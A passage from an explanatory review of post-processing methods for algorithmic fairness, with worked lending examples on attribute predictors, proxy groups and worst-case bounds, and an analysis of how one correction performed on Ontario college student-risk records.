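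The weights start at zero, which gives accurate but unequal predictions. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly for one person at a time, using only that person's inputs. If a group gets some predicted value too often, the penalty on that value rises. The developer doesn't have to store these people's records, so the algorithm can run on a stream of new applications. The developer needs recorded outcomes and groups only beforehand, to train the ordinary predictor and the attribute predictor.

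Taturyan and colleagues prove that with T such people, the amount by which the gaps exceed the tolerance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many people. The extra squared error relative to the best predictor that meets half the tolerance shrinks at the same rate. Because the method uses unlabelled data, errors in the attribute predictor add to the limits on both quantities, whereas in MBS they don't affect the limit on the gap.

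The experiments used the Law School dataset and Communities and Crime, where the task is to predict the rate of violent crime in US communities. In each dataset, 40% of the data was used for training, 40% for the correction, without labels, and 20% for testing. The method matched or beat one by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, which imposes parity during training, even when that method could also train on the correction data with its labels. Making several passes over the unlabelled data improved the results, although the theory doesn't require it.

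The guarantee is of little use on the smaller dataset, Communities and Crime. That dataset has 1,994 communities, so T is about 800 and 1/√T is about 0.035, which is about nine times the tolerance of 0.004 that Taturyan and colleagues used to show how the method converges.

### Pairing people instead of using a grid

FAUST, the method in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026), avoids both the grid and the random draws. It uses each person's ordinary prediction m and the contrast d = r₀ − r₁ from the bias score. FAUST pairs people who have a positive d, and are therefore more likely than average to be in group 0, with people who have a negative d. It uses optimal transport to find the pairing with the lowest total cost, then moves the predictions in each pair closer together.

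Suppose the groups are the same size. One student has a prediction of 0.7 and an 80% chance of being in group 0, so d is 1.2. Her partner has a prediction of 0.4 and a 40% chance of being in group 0, so d is −0.4. For exact parity, both predictions become 0.475. Her prediction moves three times as far as her partner's because her |d| is three times as large, which means that moving it does more to close the gap.

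If the developer allows some gap to remain, the result depends on how they measure it. One version of FAUST penalizes the squared distance between the two sides' predictions. With a penalty weight of 1, the students get about 0.56 and 0.45, and every other pair also moves partway together. The other version penalizes the share of people whose predictions don't match, however small the difference, so it either merges a pair completely or leaves both predictions unchanged. Merging the two students' predictions raises the loss by 0.056. If the penalty weight is above that, both students get 0.475, and if it is below, they keep 0.7 and 0.4.

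Generali Lince and colleagues link these versions to two views of equality, one that spreads the burden over everyone and one that secures equal treatment for as many people as possible. A developer might not realise that choosing a penalty also means choosing between these views. In the researchers' experiments, the squared-distance version had the better trade-off even when they measured fairness by the other standard.

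FAUST matched or beat the grid method on both of Taturyan and colleagues' datasets and ran up to 28 times faster. It also did better than FRAPPÉ, which trains a neural network to add a correction to each prediction. FRAPPÉ's errors grew as the fairness requirement tightened, and it still didn't reach parity. Guessing each person's group and then applying a correction designed for known groups is simpler, but it left much of the gap between groups.

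To set up FAUST, a developer needs the two trained predictors and data on additional people that records their groups but need not include their outcomes. The formulas are optimal if the predictors are exact. So far the formulas cover only two groups, and Generali Lince and colleagues leave a guarantee for finite samples to future work.

### Before anyone has chosen a cut-off

All the corrections for yes-or-no decisions described so far assume a fixed approval rule. If a lender applies LinearPost and later raises its threshold for everyone, for example because defaults are increasing, the gap can reopen. Xian and Zhao say the lender would have to redo the correction.

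Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), who work at the US lender Discover Financial Services, point out in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* that developers often don't know the cut-off when they build a model. Their main measure is the parity gap averaged over all possible cut-offs from 0 to 1. The average can hide a large gap at the cut-off the lender eventually picks, but developers can give more weight to the cut-offs they consider likely.

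The correction subtracts a weighted sum of simple functions of the inputs from the original score:

new score = old score − [θ₀ + θ₁w₁(x) + θ₂w₂(x) + …].

An algorithm adjusts the weights θ to reduce prediction error plus a penalty for the average gap. It doesn't need to differentiate the original model, so the method works on decision trees, which are popular for this kind of data. The corrected model is also easy to explain because its score is the original score minus a correction. For many explanation techniques, a factor's contribution to the new score is therefore its contribution to the original score minus its contribution to the correction. This helps US lenders, who must tell applicants which factors led to a refusal.

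Franks and Miroshnikov report strong trade-offs on several datasets. Like RBMD, their method uses recorded groups during training and has no attribute predictor, so it does not estimate a person's race or sex at decision time. But the best correction for demographic parity depends on the probability that a person belongs to each group, as well as the chance of a positive outcome. A correction trained this way can therefore approach the optimum only by learning some equivalent of the group probability from the inputs.

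### The methods side by side

The table adds MBS and the counterfactual averaging of Arévalo and Oliva. "Labelled data" means people whose groups and outcomes are on record.

| Method | Task | Fairness criteria | Data needed at set-up | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBS | Yes-or-no decisions | Parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | Labelled data throughout | Gap near the tolerance with enough validation data, even with a poor attribute predictor |
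| LinearPost | Any number of classes | Parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | Labelled data for the predictors, unlabelled for the weights | Gap near the tolerance with enough data if the attribute predictor is multicalibrated |
| RBMD | Yes-or-no decisions, few changes | Parity; equalized odds untested | Labelled data throughout | None |
| Chzhen and colleagues | Any number of classes, or no decision | Parity, equalized odds, a cap on changes | Labelled data for the predictors, unlabelled for the weights | Limits on loss and violations, which depend on the predictors' errors |
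| Taturyan and colleagues | Predicted numbers | Parity | Labelled data for the predictors, unlabelled for the weights | Excess gap shrinks as 1/√T, plus the attribute predictor's error |
| FAUST | Predicted numbers | Parity between two groups | Labelled data for the predictors, then people with recorded groups | Optimal with exact predictors; none yet for finite samples |
| Franks and Miroshnikov | Scores with no fixed cut-off | Mainly parity, averaged over cut-offs | Labelled data throughout | No preset limit on the gap |
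| Counterfactual averaging | Yes-or-no decisions | No chosen gap | A model that takes the group as an input | Removes only the direct influence of the group |

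## How good the attribute predictor must be

How much the attribute predictor's errors matter depends on the data the lender uses to set its threshold or weights. If the lender uses people whose groups are on record, as MBS does, it can measure the real gap between groups, so a poor predictor mainly makes the lender's decisions less accurate. If the lender uses predicted groups, as LinearPost does, the predictor's errors can leave a gap that it doesn't see.

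### Setting the rule with recorded groups

In the five-type lending example, the lender closes a parity gap of 0.24 by approving type d applicants, who mostly belong to group 1. Suppose its attribute predictor instead gives everyone of type d a 50% chance of being in either group. Their bias score drops from 12 to 0, and type b moves to the top of the list. The lender then refuses all of type b, which removes 0.16 of the gap, and a randomly chosen third of type a, which removes the other 0.08. It still reaches parity because it tracks the gap using applicants' recorded groups, but it makes 93 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 applicants, rather than 20 fewer.

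Chen and colleagues' theorem about estimation errors follows this pattern, in that only its limit on lost accuracy depends on the predictions. That limit includes a term proportional to √ε, where ε is the average distance between the estimated and true probabilities, so a lender must cut ε to a quarter of its value to halve the term. Chen and colleagues choose not to estimate how large ε will be in practice, since that depends on the data and the model.

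The corrected classifier's accuracy should be compared with that of the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap within δ, which the detailed version of the theorem in the appendix defines at the outset. The short version compares it with the accuracy of the base classifier, Ŷ. That can't be right, because with exact probabilities and unlimited validation data the limit on the loss would be zero, yet the lender in the example would still have to give up 20 correct decisions. So √ε limits the extra loss from bad predictions, on top of the unavoidable loss from closing the gap.

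The protection also depends on the lender being able to find a rule that meets the tolerance. If the predictor gave all five types a 50% chance of being in group 0, every score would be zero and no threshold could separate the types. The lender would at least notice, because none of the rules it tried would bring the gap in its validation data down to δ.

### Setting the rule with predicted groups

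Now suppose the lender has no recorded groups to check its predictor against when it sets the rule. The predictor estimates that group 0 makes up 20% of type d and 50% of type e, but the true shares are 30% and 40%. The two errors cancel, so the predictor still gives the correct share of group 0 among all applicants, which is half.

The lender calculates that approving type d will close the gap, but doing so adds 60 people from group 0 and 140 from group 1. The approval rates end up at 0.84 and 0.76, a gap of 0.08. The errors matter because the lender approves type d and refuses type e. If it treated both types alike, the errors would cancel out in the approval rates too.

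A lender with recorded groups would see the remaining gap of 0.08 and continue the correction by refusing half of type b, which loses another 20 correct decisions. It would make the same decisions with perfect probabilities, because these particular errors don't change the order of the scores. The bad predictor therefore does no harm under this method, but it leaves a gap of 0.08 under the other.

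Xian and Zhao prove a limit on this kind of damage. For each group k, they compare the predicted chance of membership with the true chance, after dividing each by its average:

ε_g = the largest value, over all groups k, of E| ĝ(X,k)/E[ĝ(X,k)] − g(X,k)/E[g(X,k)] |.

Here ĝ is the predicted attribute and g is the true one. The remaining gap is at most δ + ε_g. In the example, the lender aimed for a gap of zero (δ = 0) and ε_g is 0.08, so the bound is 0.08, and the actual gap equals it.

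Errors in the group predictions can also reduce accuracy, especially when the tolerance is strict. Take the best rule whose true gap is δ. The predictor may overstate its gap as δ + ε_g, in which case the lender wrongly rejects it. One way to get the calculated gap back down to δ is to approve a random fraction of applicants regardless of their scores and use the rule for the rest. The fraction must be

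ε_g/(δ + ε_g).

If ε_g is 0.05, this fraction is one third of applicants at a tolerance of 0.10 and five sixths at 0.01. A real lender would probably find a less wasteful method, but Xian and Zhao's limit on the extra loss is proportional to the same fraction, and they report a constructed problem where the loss matches this limit up to a constant factor. They suggest this is one reason accuracy often falls so fast as the tolerance nears zero.

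Errors in the predicted chance of repaying do less harm. They don't affect LinearPost's parity gap if the group predictions are exact, and the extra loss is at most the average error in the estimated risks, summed over the possible outputs.

### Calibration within small sets of people

The predictor doesn't have to be right about each person. LinearPost uses only a person's estimated risks and group probabilities, so it makes the same decision for everyone whose numbers match, apart from random tie-breaking. Only the make-up of each set of people with the same numbers affects the gap.

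Suppose half the people in type d have a 10% chance of being in group 0 and the other half have a 30% chance. A predictor that assigns everyone in type d a 20% chance gets every person's probability wrong. But if the lender approves the whole type, it still adds 40 people from group 0 and 160 from group 1, as it calculated, and the gap closes.

Xian and Zhao use this to tighten their limit by replacing the average individual error with the multicalibration error, which averages the errors within each set of people who get the same predictions and then adds up the sizes of those averages. If the predictor is multicalibrated in this sense, its errors add nothing to the gap, even if it predicts individuals' attributes poorly.

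The lender can still lose accuracy because the predictions are coarse. With a tolerance of 0.08, it needs to remove 0.16 of the gap. If it can't tell the two halves of type d apart, it has to approve 133 of the 200 people, chosen at random, and loses about 13 correct decisions. If it could tell them apart, it would approve the 100 people with a 10% chance of being in group 0 and lose 10.

Being right on average over all applicants is a much weaker property. A predictor that gives every applicant a 50% chance of belonging to each group has this property whenever the two groups are the same size. The predictor that was wrong about types d and e had it too.

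Underconfidence, a common form of miscalibration, affects the two methods differently. Suppose the groups are the same size and a predictor moves every probability halfway towards 50%, so that 80% becomes 65% and 20% becomes 35%. This halves every bias score for demographic parity but keeps the scores in the same order, so MBS picks a threshold half as high and makes the same decisions. LinearPost, however, calculates half the true gap, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows a true gap of 0.10.

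In their experiments, Xian and Zhao calibrated with two standard methods, Platt scaling on the smaller datasets and isotonic regression on the larger ones. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies, while isotonic regression allows any curve that never goes down. Xian and Zhao took both the risks and the group probabilities from a single model that predicts group and outcome together. This makes the condition easier to state. With two groups and two outcomes, each person gets four probabilities, and among people who get the same four, the four combinations of group and outcome should occur at those rates.

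Checking that condition takes a lot of labelled data. If a lender divides 5,000 people with recorded groups into 100 sets, each set has only 50 people, and the observed share of group 0 in a set has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The lender can more easily compare the predicted and recorded group shares among everyone the corrected system approves, because that comparison captures the part of the error that affects the parity gap. But a lender that can make this comparison can also measure the gap directly.

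### Rounding the probabilities to a guess

A common shortcut is to assign each person to their more likely group and treat that guess, called a hard proxy, as a fact. In this example, a lender has 400 applicants, 100 of each type.

| Type | Chance of being in group 0 | Guessed group | Decision | Members of group 0 | Members of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | Approve | 95 | 5 |
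| 2 | 0.55 | 0 | Refuse | 55 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 | Approve | 45 | 55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | Refuse | 5 | 95 |

The lender approves 100 of the 200 people in each guessed group, so the gap between the guessed groups is zero. But it approves 140 of the 200 real members of group 0 and 60 of the 200 real members of group 1, so the true gap is 0.40.

The unrounded probabilities give the right answer. If the lender counts each type 1 applicant as 0.95 of a member of group 0 and 0.05 of a member of group 1, and does the same for the other types, it gets 140 and 60 approvals and a gap of 0.40. Nothing was wrong with the predictor, but the lender lost information by rounding, which treats a 55% chance the same as a 95% chance.

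The guesses are right for 300 of the 400 people. The lender wrongly places 50 members of group 0 in group 1 and approves 45 of them. It also wrongly places 50 members of group 1 in group 0 and approves five of them. The errors are strongly related to the decision, and they hide the whole gap.

If the errors had nothing to do with the decision, the guesses would be more useful. Suppose that within each true group, the lender approves people with wrong guesses as often as people with right ones. Then

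gap between guessed groups = true gap × (c₀ + c₁ − 1),

where c₀ is the share of guessed group 0 who really belong to group 0, and c₁ is the same for group 1. With both at 75%, a true gap of 0.40 would look like 0.20. The lender would underestimate the problem but wouldn't miss it.

Correcting decisions with guessed group membership is harder than measuring the gap between groups with it, because the correction makes decisions depend on the guess. Suppose a lender approves 0.70 of group 0 and 0.30 of group 1, and its guesses are right for 75% of each group, with errors unrelated to the decision. The guessed groups then have approval rates of 0.60 and 0.40. The lender can equalize these rates by approving a third of the people it refused in guessed group 1. But some of those people belong to group 0, and some members of group 1 miss out because the lender guessed that they were in group 0.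 The true rates become 0.725 and 0.475, so a gap of 0.25 remains even though the guessed groups have equal approval rates.

*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* studies this situation for the method of Hardt and colleagues. It identifies conditions, including roughly this kind of independence, under which a correction based on wrong groups still reduces the bias. The example fits that result because the gap shrinks, but a lender that measured the gap using only its guessed groups would think it had closed the gap completely.

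Hard proxies also fail when the output is a predicted number. On Generali Lince and colleagues' artificial data, correcting with the guessed group left the two groups' predictions about as far apart as no correction did, while FAUST, which uses the group probabilities, brought them close together. On the Communities and Crime data, the hard proxy gave a worse trade-off than even the grid method of Taturyan and colleagues.

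Generali Lince and colleagues also suggest that a group label that is sometimes wrong is better used as one more input to the attribute predictor. Suppose an applicant's other inputs give her a 55% chance of being in group 0, and a loan officer's guesses are right 80% of the time in both groups, whatever the other inputs. By Bayes' rule, her chance rises to 83% if the officer guesses group 0 and falls to 23% if the officer guesses group 1. A perfect label would move it to 100% or 0%, making the correction the same as when groups are known, and a useless label would leave it at 55%.

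### The worst case

An organisation that has only predicted group labels and a rough idea of how often they are wrong, perhaps from the predictor's results on another dataset, can still calculate the largest gap between groups consistent with what it knows. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) derives this upper bound for equalized odds and a post-hoc correction that minimises it.

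The idea is easiest to follow for approval rates. In the table of 400 applicants, each guessed group has 200 people, of whom 100 get loans and 50 are in the wrong group. Suppose the lender doesn't know which 50. At one extreme, it refused all the misplaced members of group 1 and approved all the misplaced members of group 0. Group 0 would then have 150 approvals out of 200 and group 1 only 50, a gap of 0.50. At the opposite extreme, group 1's approval rate would be higher by 0.50. The true gap of 0.40 is close to the worst case.

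When the guessed groups are the same size and a share u of each is wrong, the worst case is

gap between guessed groups + 2u,

as long as each guessed group has enough approvals and refusals for the extremes to be possible. This sets a demanding standard for hard proxies. To be certain of a gap below 0.05 without any other information, the lender would need guesses that are right more than 97.5% of the time, and it would have to equalize the guessed groups exactly. For equalized odds, it would have to do the calculation once for people who repay and once for people who default, using the error rate for each, and take the larger result.

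Equalizing true positive rates across the guessed groups isn't always the safest choice. Suppose 400 people would repay, with 200 in each guessed group. Everyone in guessed group 0 belongs there, but 50 people in guessed group 1 are actually in group 0, so the true groups have 250 and 150 members. The lender approves 60 of these people in each guessed group. If all 50 misplaced people get loans, the true positive rates are 0.44 for group 0 and 0.07 for group 1, a gap of 0.37. If none of them do, group 1's rate is higher by 0.16.

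The lender can balance these two possibilities by approving 76 people in guessed group 1 instead of 60. The gap is then at most 0.27 in either direction. Bharti and colleagues work out the general conditions under which equalizing the guessed groups minimizes the worst-case gap.

These limits are very cautious because they allow for any relationship between the errors and the decisions. A lender with well-calibrated probabilities for its own applicants doesn't need the limits, since it can add up the probabilities to calculate the gap, as in the table. The limits are more appropriate when the predictor comes from elsewhere and nobody has checked it on these applicants.

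### Tests with deliberately weak predictors

Chen and colleagues ran three tests of how MBS performs when predictions are inaccurate. In the first, they added random errors to the estimated probabilities of both the outcome and the group, on the Adult census data and on the CelebA photographs (predicting "Attractive", with sex as the sensitive attribute). At the strongest setting, the errors ranged from −0.10 to +0.20 and averaged about 0.08 in size. The parity gap on the test data stayed below the tolerance or fluctuated around it, and accuracy mostly fell by less than one percentage point.

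This is encouraging, but random errors are the mildest kind. They are unrelated to the applicant's characteristics, so they tend to cancel out across any large set of applicants. A predictor that systematically misjudges one kind of applicant, as in the example where type d looked evenly split, could reduce accuracy much more.

The second test weakened the predictor in a more realistic way. Chen and colleagues trained the attribute predictor for the same photographs with increasingly strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. The predictor got worse at recognising sex, but the corrected classifier's accuracy and parity gap didn't get noticeably worse. Moderate weight decay improved accuracy slightly in some cases. One possible reason is that weight decay often makes a model less confident without changing the order of its predictions much, and MBS depends mainly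 on that order.

For the third test, Chen and colleagues used CLIP, a general-purpose model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text and that nobody had trained for this task. They compared each face with four short descriptions, such as "a photo of Attractive Male", and converted the four similarities into probabilities for the combinations of sex and attractiveness. The base classifier was still an ordinary network trained on CelebA, and they still chose the rule using labelled photographs. Each cell gives test accuracy, then the equalized odds gap, in percent.

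| Tolerance | Predictor trained on CelebA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.9 / 23.8 | 81.6 / 24.1 |
| δ = 10 | 80.9 / 6.7 | 80.5 / 6.2 |
| δ = 5 | 80.1 / 2.2 | 79.9 / 1.0 |
| δ = 1 | 79.3 / 4.0 | 79.1 / 5.4 |

The base classifier was slightly less accurate in the CLIP experiment. Allowing for that, the correction lowered accuracy by almost the same amount with either predictor, about 2.5 points at the strictest tolerance. The test gap again rose when δ fell from 5% to 1%. This happened with two very different predictors, which supports the explanation that the validation and test photographs differ.

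Sex is probably easy to recognise in photographs of celebrities, though, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often CLIP got it right. Race is much harder to infer from nine facts about a defendant, and on COMPAS the same method did worse than one that used recorded race.

Generali Lince and colleagues report that, for numerical predictions, FAUST also remained effective when they added noise to its two predictors and when the predictors were miscalibrated.

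### When the inputs contain little information about the group

An attribute predictor can score poorly because the model is bad or because the inputs reveal little about the group. For demographic parity, the second case is mostly favorable. A classifier that uses only X can't treat two groups very differently if their inputs have nearly the same distribution. Its parity gap is at most half the average size of r₀ − r₁, the contrast between the groups in the bias score. If the inputs reveal nothing about the group, the gap is zero and no correction is needed.

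The lender can use this to spot a bad predictor. In the five-type example, the base classifier approves 72% of group 0 and 48% of group 1. Someone who guessed "group 0" for every approved applicant and "group 1" for everyone else would be right about 72% of group 0 and 52% of group 1, an average of 62%. An attribute predictor with a lower average misses information already in the lender's decisions. For any parity gap G, the predictor's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, should be at least (1 + G)/2.

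Closing a small parity gap can sacrifice as many correct decisions as closing a large one. Suppose the inputs in the five-type example were much less informative about group, so that every probability of being in group 0 moved nine tenths of the way to 50%. Type a would have a 53% chance of being in group 0, and type d a 47% chance. The parity gap would be only 0.024, but each reversal would also reduce it by a tenth as much. The lender would still have to approve all of type d to reach parity and would still lose 20 correct decisions per 1,000 applicants, so each point of gap removed would reduce accuracy ten times as much as before.

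Under equal opportunity, by contrast, a gap can exist even when the inputs reveal nothing about the group. Suppose two types of applicant are equally common, and each type is split evenly between the two groups.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying in group 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Chance of repaying in group 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Chance of repaying overall | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The lender approves type 1 and refuses type 2, so it approves half of each group and the parity gap is zero. But type 1 contains 75% of the repayers in group 0 and only 58% of those in group 1, so the true positive rates differ by 0.17. An attribute predictor that estimates only p(A|X) gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to each group, which is correct but doesn't help the lender address this difference. The lender needs the joint predictor, p(Y,A|X), from which it can calculate that 56% of the repayers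 in type 1 belong to group 0.

Even with exact joint probabilities, which no attribute predictor could improve on, the lender can't equalize the true positive rates unless it approves both types at the same rate. The most accurate way to do that is to approve everybody, but the lender then makes 100 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 applicants. If it knew each person's group, it could close the gap by approving 40% of the type 2 applicants in group 1. This wouldn't reduce accuracy, because those applicants are as likely to repay as to default.

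### When the population changes

The guarantees for MBS and LinearPost assume that new applicants resemble the people whose data the lender used to set the rule. A lender that advertises in a new region or changes its application form may break this assumption.

The easiest change to handle is a different mix of the same types. Suppose the lender in the five-type example has been approving types a to d, which closed the parity gap. Later, type d falls from 200 applicants per 1,000 to 100 and type e rises from 200 to 300, but nothing else about either type changes. The two groups' approval rates become 0.72 and 0.68, leaving a gap of 0.04. The attribute predictor is still correct, so a lender using LinearPost could recalculate its weights from the new applications without asking anyone for their group. With MBS, it would need to get new labelled data or reweight the old data to match the new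 mix.

If the link between the inputs and the group changes, the lender can't detect the problem from its applications. In the original mix, 50% of type e belonged to group 0. If an advertising campaign attracts different people and that share rises to 70%, the lender still receives the same applications and makes the same decisions. But group 0 now has 540 members and 400 approvals, and group 1 has 460 members and 400 approvals, so group 1's approval rate is higher by 0.13. The attribute predictor still gives type e a 50% chance of belonging to group 0, so the gap calculated from its predictions is still zero, and LinearPost would change nothing.

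Changes in repayment cause other problems. In a recession, fewer people of each type might repay. If the lender keeps its decisions the same, the parity gap doesn't change, but the true positive and false positive rates can shift because different people now count as repayers. If the lender raises its threshold, it has to redo the correction.

An attribute predictor trained by someone else carries a similar risk from the first day, because the people in its training data may differ from the lender's own applicants. CLIP worked well despite this risk because Chen and colleagues chose the rule on labelled photographs from the same collection as the test photographs. A lender that combined a borrowed predictor with a rule based only on predicted groups would not have this check.

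The only reliable way to detect a change in the link between inputs and groups is to record the groups of some recent applicants. For the shift in type e, a lender with a random sample of 1,000 people could estimate the gap of 0.13 with a standard error of about 0.025, which is small enough to detect the gap. With 100 people, the standard error would be about 0.08, and the lender could easily mistake the gap for chance.

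## A test on student records from an Ontario college

Chen and colleagues tested MBS on public benchmark data and gave the attribute predictor every input. McConvey and colleagues tested it in a harder setting, where a college has bought a risk model and can't look inside it. They ran MBS and five other post-hoc corrections on the records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario. MBS evened out one error rate between genders, but it did so by removing more than half of the correctly flagged students from the advisers' lists.

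### The replica and the six corrections

An early-warning system predicts which new students will finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact those who seem unlikely to finish. McConvey and Guha (2024), in *This is not a data problem*, had already studied how the college uses data and algorithms. The new study draws on that fieldwork, in which staff described a purchased platform and said they couldn't change which algorithm it used.

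McConvey and colleagues couldn't run corrections on the purchased model, so they built a replica from gradient-boosted trees, with one model for domestic students and one for international students. The replica uses 46 facts known at enrolment, such as school grades, programme and postal code. They trained it on half of the records, used a quarter to calibrate it and set up the corrections, and tested the replica and the corrections on the remaining 42,138.

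The replica predicts success for anyone with at least about a 50% chance of finishing, whereas the real system labels fixed shares of students. An earlier audit, *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines* (McConvey, Das and colleagues, 2026), names the college as Centennial and reports that its system always labels the bottom 23% of students high risk and the next 27% medium risk. Lowering the cut-off for everybody would change nothing in that system, so the caseloads below apply to the experiment and not to Centennial's advisers.

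"Positive" means predicted to succeed. A false negative is a student who would have finished anyway and takes up an adviser's time. A false positive is a student who will withdraw, fail or transfer, and whom no adviser contacts. (Some of those who transfer may not need any help.)

The table shows how many of the 42,138 decisions each correction changed.

| Correction | What it does | Age | Gender | Residency |
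|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Sets one new cut-off for everybody | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrates the score within each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject option | Reverses borderline decisions according to group | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| MBS | Reverses decisions with high bias scores | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
| Lohia and colleagues' method, adapted | Corrects decisions that depend on the attribute | 86 | 0 | 706 |
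| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Gives every group a positive rate of about 50% | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

None of the methods did well. The last one flagged about half of all students, or roughly 100 per adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students. The reject option and the adapted method of Lohia and colleagues both treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students are the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often, so both corrections widened the gap.

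### What MBS changed

For gender, MBS met a limit of 0.05 on the equal opportunity gap.

| | True positive rate, before | After | False positive rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.561 | 0.837 |
| Men | 0.931 | 0.995 | 0.406 | 0.734 |
| Unknown gender | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.292 | 0.667 |

Nearly all of the 4,842 changed predictions went from "at risk" to "likely to succeed". About 3,400 of these students did not finish, based on a calculation from the published rates. The number of flagged students fell from about 7,450 to 2,600. The share of non-finishers among them rose, but only because the list was so short. Before the correction, the list contained 53% of all the students who would not finish, and afterwards it contained 22%. Accuracy fell from about 84% to 79%, compared with 74% if no students had been flagged.

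Every gap between the groups narrowed, including the ones MBS wasn't set to reduce. The largest difference in false positive rates fell from 0.27 to 0.17, and the largest difference in positive rates fell from 0.43 to 0.15. Judged by the gaps alone, the classifier improved on all three criteria.

MBS made no changes for age, and equal opportunity required none, since the true positive rates across age groups already lay between 0.937 and 0.979. The model did miss 67% of the non-finishers over 35, compared with 43% of those under 25, but equal opportunity only compares results for students who finished.

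For residency, the true positive rates were 0.921 for domestic and 0.981 for international students, a gap of 0.060. With the gap limited to 0.05, the search produced a rule that predicted failure for every student. McConvey and colleagues then relaxed the limit to 0.10, which the uncorrected model already met. MBS changed 76 decisions and left a gap of 0.057.

### Eighteen students

The gap between women and men was only 0.035 before the correction. The third group, "unknown gender", broke the limit. It has 42 members in the test data and 154 in the whole dataset, and combines students with non-binary identities, students who chose "Other" or "Prefer not to say", and students with no recorded gender. Eighteen of the 42 finished their programmes, and the model had predicted this for 12 of them.

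In a group with 18 finishers, each one accounts for 5.6 percentage points of the true positive rate. Once the rate for women is close to 1, one missed student is enough to exceed a limit of 0.05. The records used to choose the rule contain about as many students of unknown gender as the test set, so the same problem probably arose there.

The sample is too small to measure a gap to within 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the original rate of 0.667 runs from 0.43 to 0.88. After the correction, the published interval is 1.00 to 1.00, but that is an artefact of the bootstrap, which resamples the observed students and so can't produce a mistake if the sample contains none. A perfect result for 18 people is compatible with a true rate as low as about 0.81.

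Only 15 of the 4,842 changed decisions concerned students of unknown gender: the six finishers whom the model had missed and nine students who didn't finish. Advisers would have seen 17 of the group's 24 non-finishers before the correction and eight after it. The other 4,827 changes concerned women and men, whose rates had already been close enough before the correction.

### A rule that sees only the risk score

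McConvey and colleagues report in their implementation appendix that they trained a logistic regression to predict each student's group from the calibrated risk score alone, rather than from the full inputs. The classifier's confidence also depends only on that score. Two students with the same risk score therefore have the same bias score, so MBS must treat them alike and can reverse decisions only for whole ranges of the risk score.

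Corrections that use recorded groups, such as the reject option, can give two students with identical risk scores different support by applying different group thresholds to them. MBS as the appendix describes it cannot do this, although the paper's discussion section suggests that it can.

For gender, the correction almost certainly amounted to lowering the cut-off for everyone. To reach the missed students of unknown gender, MBS had to take everyone with similar scores off the list, more than 300 other students for each missed student.

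A correction that could tell the groups apart would have had a much easier job. Suppose the college had lowered the cut-off only for the 42 students of unknown gender, until the model recognised 17 of the 18 finishers. Their true positive rate would have been 0.944, within 0.05 of both other groups, and at most 15 decisions would have changed. (This is with hindsight, since a real rule has to be chosen on other records.)

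The college could have done this, because it knows its students' gender. Gender and age are among the replica's inputs, and there is a separate model for each residency status. If the attribute predictor had received this information, it would have been almost perfect, and MBS would have become a separate threshold for each group. The simulated contract didn't rule out giving the predictor this information, since McConvey and colleagues gave the college's full input data to their version of Lohia and colleagues' method.

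### Why residency failed

McConvey and colleagues attribute the residency failure to unequal base rates. About 84% of international students finish, compared with 66% of domestic students. But GetFair, which also applies a single cut-off to everyone, reduced the residency gap to 0.033 with an accuracy of about 84%. So even a rule that uses only the score could achieve a gap below 0.05.

The more likely cause is the direction of the search. The appendix describes a rule that reverses decisions with bias scores above a threshold. But if group 1 is ahead, the method of Chen and colleagues has to reverse those with the lowest scores instead. International students were ahead, so if McConvey and colleagues coded them as group 1, the search went in the wrong direction.

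About four fifths of the flagged students were domestic, so a borderline score suggests that a student is domestic. Students just above the cut-off therefore get large positive bias scores, and those just below it get large negative ones. A rule that reverses only predictions with high bias scores can move borderline students from "likely to succeed" to "at risk", but not the other way. As the rule's threshold falls, it moves more students, until all of them are labelled "at risk". That would explain both the all-negative result and the direction of the 76 changes.

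Almost all of the 76 were international students, which seems odd because the rule doesn't take residency as an input. They probably shared a score that few domestic students had. The calibration method gives groups of students the same score, and McConvey and colleagues calibrated the two models separately.

Unequal base rates contributed to the gender result. About 78% of women, 69% of men, and 43% of students of unknown gender finish. Under a shared cut-off, groups with lower scores tend to have lower true positive and false positive rates. Moving that cut-off brings the groups' rates closer together mainly at the extremes, where the model predicts the same thing for nearly everyone. Unequal base rates don't prevent equal opportunity when each group has its own cut-off.

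### The choice of criterion

In lending, equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay are approved at the same rate in every group. Here the positive decision means that advisers leave a student alone, so the same criterion requires that successful students are spared unnecessary meetings at the same rate in every group. It places no constraint on how often advisers miss students who need help.

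If the college had made "at risk" the positive class, equal opportunity would have compared the share of non-finishers that the model flags in each group. Before the correction, the model flagged 44% of non-finishers among women, 59% among men and 71% among students of unknown gender. Afterwards, the shares were 16%, 27% and 33%. The rule that MBS chose would not have met a limit of 0.05 on the gap between groups.

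Changing the criterion isn't enough, though, because a system that flags nobody has no gap of any kind. The accuracy requirement is supposed to rule out such systems, but McConvey and colleagues set the minimum at 70%, and flagging nobody would achieve 74%. Plain accuracy also treats a missed student and an unnecessary meeting as equally bad. If the college considers a missed student three times as bad, it should predict success only for students with more than a 75% chance of finishing. Removing a student with a 45% chance of finishing from the list would then be as bad as 1.2 unnecessary meetings (3 × 0.55 − 0.45), rather than 0.1, and MBS would reverse other decisions first.

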